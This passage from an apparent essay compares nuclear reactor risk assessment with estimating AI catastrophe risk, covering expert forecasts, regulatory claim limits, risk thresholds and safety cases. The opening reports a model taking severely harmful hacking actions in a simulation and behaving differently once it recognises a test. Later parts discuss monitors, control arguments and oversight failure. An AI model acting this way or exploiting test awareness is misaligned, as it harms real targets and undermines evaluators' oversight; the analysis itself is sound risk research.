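The incidents are more useful for deciding what belongs in the tree. The loss-of-control pathway began with a system that has harmful aims, but Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything except their assigned task. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model played down evidence that its targets were real. An analyst who had drawn only the branch for harmful aims would have missed these cases. Anthropic's checks before release also missed them, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the rules.

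Once investigators know of such a situation, they can recreate it and measure how a model responds. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Event trees use this sort of number, the probability of failure given a particular demand. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

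A model's stated belief that nobody real is involved may matter less than it seems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has described the situation as simulated. That seems right for failures, but good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

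### Forecasts by experts

The remaining option is to skip the tree and ask people how likely the catastrophe is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and subject experts made forecasts and spent months trying to persuade each other. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The discussions did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

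In a newer survey covering a much shorter period, 2025 to 2030, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

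If P is the probability of a catastrophe within T years and the yearly rate λ is constant, then

λ = −ln(1 − P) ÷ T

For the tournament, T is about 78 years.

| Forecast | Probability | Yearly rate | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | 0.38% | 4.9×10⁻⁵ | 20,000 years |
| Extinction by 2100, AI experts | 3% | 3.9×10⁻⁴ | 2,600 years |
| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, superforecasters | 2.1% | 2.8×10⁻⁴ | 3,600 years |
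| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, AI experts | 12% | 1.6×10⁻³ | 610 years |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030, survey | 21.5% | 4.8×10⁻² | 21 years |

Much of the gap between the last row and the others comes from their definitions, since a loss of $100 billion is a far smaller event than the death of 800 million people. The survey's figures are also hard to combine. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. But the risks clearly overlap, because one attack with an AI-designed weapon could count under several of them, and the separate figures don't show how much.

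A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI because it treats 2027 as exactly as dangerous as 2090, although the systems will be very different. Suppose that the whole 12% in the fourth row fell in the 2030s. The rate would then be 1.3% a year for that decade, eight times the value in the table, and zero in every other year. After a safe 2030s, someone who had assumed a constant rate would lower their estimate of the remaining risk only slightly, to about 10%, while someone who had placed all the risk in that decade would lower it to zero.

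Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term forecasts weren't noticeably more or less worried about the long term. So these results give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

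In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Forecasters have neither for human extinction by AI, so they must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't demonstrate skill with very rare events. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who says 1% for events with a one-in-a-million chance loses only 0.0001 points each time the event doesn't happen, even though the forecast is 10,000 times too high.

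One reply is that a government has to take some view of the risk, because doing nothing is only sensible if the risk is small enough. A few months earlier, Scott Alexander had argued in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a number is at least clearer than a word like "unlikely", which one person may use for 1 in 10 and another for 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points and still object that stating a guess to a decimal place makes it look like a measurement.

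On the narrower question of whether these forecasts could serve as inputs to a PRA, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. The ESBWR has no operating record either, but engineers can check its valves and its physics separately, while a forecast of AI catastrophe has no parts that can be checked this way. The disagreement among forecasters is still informative, because an eightfold gap that remained after months of argument suggests that the available evidence doesn't determine the answer to within a factor of ten.

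### The nuclear counterparts

Each of these sources resembles something that nuclear analysts already use.

| Source for AI | Nuclear counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | Tests of pumps and valves | A model may recognise the test |
| Estimates of rare outputs | Estimates of rare floods from shorter records | Attackers can seek out the rare case |
| Experts' conversion of benchmark scores | Estimates of operators' errors | The attacker's tools improve every few months |
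| Incidents | Precursors | No agreed denominator or model of the remaining barriers |
| Forecasts of catastrophe | Engineers' overall judgement, as with the Space Shuttle | Shuttle flights soon tested the judgement |

The first row matters most because the ESBWR's PRA relies mainly on component data. A valve that opens on 999 of 1,000 test demands may do worse in a real accident, where the steam is hotter or the battery weaker. Engineers can look for such differences and recreate them in the next test. An AI model, however, might behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test, and making the test more realistic only helps if the model can't distinguish it from real use.

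## What can a risk figure be used for if it cannot be validated?

The NRC certified the ESBWR without an operating record against which to check its core damage frequency. It could do so because its decision didn't depend on the exact number. In its evaluation, the NRC attributes the figure of 1.65×10⁻⁸ per year, or about one in 60 million reactor-years, to GE Hitachi and does not certify it as a fact about the plant. The NRC itself concludes that the design meets the goal of a core damage frequency below 1×10⁻⁴ per year and is safer than the boiling water reactors already running.

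The ESBWR would meet the goal even if its true core damage frequency were 1,000 times GE's figure. The rate would then be 1.65×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, about a sixth of the goal. A much smaller error would undermine GE's claim that the ESBWR has the lowest core damage frequency of any advanced design. If the true rate were about 31 times GE's figure, it would equal the 5.09×10⁻⁷ that Westinghouse gives for its AP1000.

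The conclusion that the ESBWR is safer than existing plants is fragile too, because an error of 1,000-fold would put it in the middle of their range. The NRC's staff therefore didn't rely on the number alone. They took the types of accident that contribute most to the risk at existing plants and looked at what the ESBWR does about each:

- When an existing plant loses all AC power, its safety depends heavily on how long its batteries last. The ESBWR can keep the core covered for 72 hours.
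- If the control rods don't go in, existing plants rely more on their operators. The ESBWR injects boron automatically.
- Existing plants have large pipes that recirculate water through the core, and one of them could break. The ESBWR has no such pipes.

The staff judged from differences like these that it was reasonable to expect a substantially lower core damage frequency, although they noted uncertainty about the reliability of squib valves and digital controls. Someone could accept this reasoning without deciding whether the true rate is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

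The NRC also wants the chance that the containment fails after core damage to be below 0.1. GE's value for all accidents at power is about 0.11, slightly over the goal. The NRC still certified the design, which suggests that it uses these goals to guide its judgement rather than as strict limits.

### Choosing between designs

Comparing the risk of two versions of a plant is easier than measuring the risk of either. Many errors in a PRA affect both versions equally, so the comparison can be right even if both totals are wrong. GE used its PRA this way from early on. According to the transcript of an April 2006 NRC meeting, Rick Wachowiak explained that an owner who finds a possible common-cause failure in an existing plant can do little except check the parts more carefully. Designers of a new plant can still add a different kind of system.

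The NRC lists several changes that GE made because of the PRA.

| Problem | GE's change |
|---|---|
| A leak from fire-suppression pipes could flood rooms and disable several sets of equipment | Rerouted the pipes |
| A fire could cut off low-pressure injection | Added physically separate flow paths |
| The isolation condensers depended on certain power supplies | Added extra drain valves |
| The main control systems could all fail together | Chose which safety functions the backup control system should also trigger |
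| Digital controls could start equipment by mistake | Improved the controls |
| A melted core could attack the concrete under the vessel | Added a cooling device to the floor |

The floor device is a layer of sloping pipes laid side by side below the reactor vessel. If molten fuel falls onto it, valves open and water from the elevated pools flows through the pipes and over the debris. The valves open only when the temperature shows that the fuel has arrived, because molten fuel that drops into deep water can cause a steam explosion. GE assumed that with more than 1.5 metres of water on the floor, such an explosion would destroy the structure that supports the vessel.

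GE installed this device as protection in case the measures to prevent core damage failed. Taken literally, the headline figure would give little reason to install it, since a core would melt at most once in 60 million years.

The PRA also produced operating rules. GE had assumed that no plant would face a hurricane with its containment and reactor vessel open and little water above the core, so it listed this as a condition for future owners. The NRC's staff found that GE's first list of such assumptions was incomplete, and GE extended it. Owners also have to update the PRA to match the plant they build.

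Comparing designs still has limits if the model omits important accidents. Suppose an extra valve lowers the calculated core damage frequency by 3×10⁻⁹, or 18%. If accidents missing from the model add 1×10⁻⁶, the valve lowers the true total by only 0.3%. The valve is still an improvement, but the money might have done more good elsewhere, and the PRA couldn't show where.

### Leaving room for later discoveries

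GE aimed far below the NRC's goal. The Electric Power Research Institute had asked for a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year in new designs. Wachowiak told the 2006 meeting that GE wanted a frequency below 10⁻⁶ and was trying to get below 10⁻⁷ for the accidents it knew about. He said GE set such a low target because the design was unfinished, and "as things come up we have room to address them".

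George Apostolakis had been about to make the same point, but he objected to GE's claim to be demonstrating that the plant met the goals. Because the PRA was incomplete, a low result couldn't demonstrate this, although a result three orders of magnitude below the goal made it likely. But a result above the goal would already have meant trouble. An incomplete PRA can therefore give a stronger reason to reject a design than to approve one.

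The margin leaves room for accidents the analysts missed. The ESBWR would still meet the goal if those accidents were 6,000 times as frequent as all the accidents behind the headline figure combined. Adding fires, floods, high winds and shutdown has so far used about 0.1% of the margin. We need much less evidence to believe that the remaining margin is enough than to believe that the model is complete.

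### Limits on credit for safety systems

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits how low a failure probability an operator can claim. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) generally sets the limit for common-cause failure at 1 in 100,000 demands, even if the calculation gives a lower figure. ONR describes this limit as its judgement of the best claim that current data and methods could support for a simple system. It expects a higher figure for complex or novel systems, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't rule out a figure below the limit if an operator can make an exceptionally strong case.

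The guide that ONR gives its inspectors sets further limits on how reliable an operator can claim a safety system to be.

| Safety system | Lowest failure probability normally accepted, per demand |
|---|---|
| Relies on one kind of equipment | 1 in 10,000 (exceptionally 1 in 100,000) |
| Uses complex technology | Around 1 in 10, which ONR interprets as 0.3 |
| Shares parts with a system that isn't for safety | Around 1 in 10 |
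| Could fail because of the same fault it protects against | No credit |

Operators can argue for an exception here too, but they have to supply the evidence. Inspectors should assume that several weaker systems have a common cause of failure unless the operator clearly shows that they don't.

Suppose a disturbance happens once a year and only one safety system can prevent it from causing an accident. If the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for one system is 1 in 10,000, the operator can't claim an accident rate below 1 in 10,000 per year, even if the system's calculated failure probability is 1 in a billion. To claim 1 in 100 million per year, the operator would need two systems at the limit and good evidence that nothing could disable both. ONR warns that combined failure probabilities below 1 in a million can be very hard to demonstrate, and prefers designs that don't depend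 on them.

Claim limits give designers a reason to add a different kind of protection instead of refining the argument for the one they have. The drawback is that designers may get no extra credit for a better valve once the system has reached its limit.

Some requirements apply whatever the calculated risk. Under ONR's single failure criterion, no single random failure in the systems that provide a safety function should prevent that function. An operator can't avoid this requirement by showing that the failure is very rare. In the 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR also asks the operators of the most hazardous sites to study severe accidents in case their other analyses are "incorrect or incomplete". ONR warns them not to dismiss an accident sequence only because its frequency is low.

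The US Navy's submarine programme goes furthest in this. It certifies on the basis of facts that somebody can check, such as test results for the hull's material, rather than PRAs. Even so, Touzet and colleagues found that submarine engineers use probabilities for new technology with no track record. One team estimated the likelihood of lithium-ion battery fires to help decide how to modify the design.

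Nobody has worked out equivalent limits for AI, but the nuclear limits suggest how they might work. Suppose a developer's monitor missed 1% of harmful actions in tests. Under the nuclear limits, it would count as complex technology and be assumed to miss 30%. To claim that fewer than one harmful action in a million gets through, the developer would need 12 monitors with no common weakness. Twelve copies of one model would count as one monitor, and a monitor with the same weights as the system it watches might get no credit.

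These limits would seem harsh to a developer whose monitor really misses only 1%, but they would protect the public if that figure came from tests that the system had recognised as tests.

### Proposed limits on AI risk

Several researchers want governments to set a maximum risk for AI, as they do for other dangerous technologies. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They found that in all four industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that their products are safe enough, while AI relied mainly on voluntary commitments.

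Even nuclear regulators disagree on the limit for core damage frequency. Behrens and Özcan give it as 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for the United States, though the NRC calls that figure a goal, and 10⁻⁵ for France. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and requires operators to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Operators therefore need to estimate how much each improvement would lower the risk, which can be easier than estimating the total.

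Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a much stricter limit for AI. In comments published with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, he asked companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, a level he said was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. By contrast, he said, companies admit to risks of between one in ten and one in three.

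Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's goal for core damage and 100 times stricter than its goal for large releases, and it is close to the core damage frequency GE calculated for the ESBWR. A stricter limit makes sense if the accident could affect everyone on Earth, but the comparison with reactors doesn't show that anyone could verify that an AI system meets it. By the rule of three, verifying this from experience would take 300 million years without a loss of control, which is presumably why Russell asks for a proof instead of a record of safe operation.

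Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first bomb test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

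Tegmark and three of his students suggested how to start such a calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game between a weaker AI system and a stronger one that tries to outwit it, and rated both players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent scores about 91% of the points on average. They then calculated how often a chain of increasingly capable overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and 9% of the time in a war game. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant was about 90%.

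This is the probability of losing control of one very powerful system, rather than a yearly rate, and it depends on how well simple games represent real oversight. Tegmark's main argument for calculating it is political. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him saying it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He thinks that if several companies used the same method, the results would create pressure for them all to comply with safety rules.

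Compton's number is also a warning, because people still cite it as a model of careful calculation although they don't agree on what it was. Some give the odds as one in three million, but the passage usually quoted from the 1959 interview gives about three in a million, which is nine times as high.

A limit on a risk that nobody can measure could lead to this sort of false precision. It could also give a company a reason to adjust its assumptions until the result falls just below the limit. GE kept its core damage frequency low partly by changing pipes and valves, which the NRC could inspect. An AI developer could lower its risk estimate by assuming fewer attackers or a better monitor, and a regulator would have more trouble showing that the assumption was wrong.

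One reply is that a rough estimate is enough if it is far from the limit. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance of losing control at one in ten over 20 years. That is about 0.5% per year, or 500,000 times Russell's limit. Even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit.

This works only for rejecting a system. If the estimates ranged from one in a billion to one in a thousand, they would fall on both sides of Russell's limit, and a regulator would have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Companies do not get it in the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied.

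In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider limits on risk more principled than limits on a model's capabilities, but much harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. The risk figure is then used to justify the capability limits, and nobody has to measure the risk for each release. But someone still has to work out which capabilities would exceed the acceptable risk, and an error there would affect every later decision.

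Touzet and colleagues describe a more direct approach, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. They also want analysts to report how uncertain each estimate is. A regulator could then compare the limit with the pessimistic end of the estimated range, which would give companies a reason to collect better evidence.

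### What rules and companies now require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to modelling large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and to estimating the probability and severity of the harm. But they can express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They also define their own levels of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. A company can therefore follow the Code without stating a yearly probability.

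The companies' own safety frameworks also rely mostly on capabilities. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's framework used "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind's used "critical capability levels", none of which is a probability of catastrophe. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own progress, and it applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare than waiting for a measurement. GE similarly left room for problems it hadn't found yet.

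Anthropic also publishes risk reports. In 2026 it concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low. It expressed this conclusion as a word rather than a yearly probability.

METR, the outside evaluator, examined this conclusion in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring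 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These findings are compatible, since an evaluator can think a risk is probably low and still find the evidence for that judgment poor. The NRC was in a better position with the ESBWR, because its staff could explain the low figure by pointing to particular features of the plant. METR's main explanation for the low risk was that the models didn't yet have a particular capability.

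### Safety cases and arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The case should also list "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail. British nuclear operators must submit safety cases to ONR, and AI companies have begun to adopt the idea.

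The simplest safety case for an AI model is an argument from inability, which claims that the model can't do the harm even if someone wants it to. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help amateur groups black out part of a power grid. It could make four supporting claims:

1. Every realistic attack includes at least one of a few difficult steps that amateurs can't do alone.
2. The test tasks are no harder than those steps.
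3. The model failed all the test tasks.
4. The testers got the model's best performance, and it wasn't hiding its abilities.

If all four are true, it doesn't matter what the model's aims are or how many groups try. The developer also doesn't need to know how often attacks happen. But the argument covers only this attack, by these groups, with this model and these tools.

The second claim involves what Touzet and colleagues call "substitution". Nobody can test a real attack on a grid, so the developer replaces it with something testable. A gap between the real attack and its substitute would weaken the case even if the tests were perfect.

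To assess confidence in the whole case, a reviewer can start with each claim. If she is 95% sure of each and her doubts are independent, her confidence that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Her doubts may be related. If they all came from the same possible mistake, her confidence in the whole case could be as high as 95%, and if at most one claim could be false, it would be 80%. To be 99% sure of the whole case with independent doubts, she would need to be about 99.75% sure of each claim. Touzet and colleagues report the same difficulty with real safety cases, whose arguments may have many more than four parts.

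A PRA of the same danger would start with the attackers. The analyst might estimate that 50 amateur groups a year try to attack a grid with the model's help, that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and that one success in 50 kills more than 50 people:

50 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.001 per year

This is one such disaster every 1,000 years, and every input is invented.

| | Safety case | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 81% confidence that the model can't help | One disaster per 1,000 years |
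| Hardest evidence to get | That the tests stand in for a real attack | The number of attempts and their success rate |
| Effect of a better model | The argument can fail all at once | The frequency rises |
| Typical blind spot | Evidence against the developer's claim | Attacks missing from the model |

The 81% doesn't mean that there is a 19% chance of disaster. If the argument is wrong, the model may still help only a little. Someone who accepts both analyses could use the PRA's result for the case in which the argument fails, and assume that the model adds no risk if the argument holds. The model's contribution is then

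0.19 × 0.001 ≈ 1.9×10⁻⁴ per year

or about one disaster every 5,000 years. To get below Russell's one in 100 million, the reviewer's doubt about the safety case would have to fall from 19% to 1 in 100,000. No test of the model alone could justify that much confidence in four claims about the real world.

The two methods also encourage different mistakes. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show it is unsafe. To build a PRA, analysts list ways for things to go wrong, although they can leave some out. Touzet and colleagues recommend using a PRA as evidence within a safety case, so that analysts look for possible accidents before anyone argues that they won't happen.

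### When inability runs out

Suppose the developer's next model completes two of the 20 test tasks. The analyst can update the PRA by raising the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to, say, 3 in 1,000, which triples the frequency. The safety case can't be adjusted this way because its third claim is now false, so the developer needs a different argument.

The change can also happen without a new model, if someone finds better tools or instructions for the old one. A careful developer therefore leaves a margin between what the model can do in tests and what would be dangerous. The size of that margin depends on a forecast of progress, and such forecasts can underestimate how fast progress will be, as most of the biosecurity specialists' forecasts did for the virology test.

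*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two arguments that could replace the argument that a model is unable to cause harm. A developer could argue that its safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm (control), or that the model wouldn't try (trustworthiness). A control argument needs evidence about monitors and shutdown procedures, and a trustworthiness argument needs evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. METR found Anthropic's evidence least convincing in these areas.

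Developers may not have long to improve it. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continues, a safety margin that would have lasted a year at the earlier rate will last about six months.
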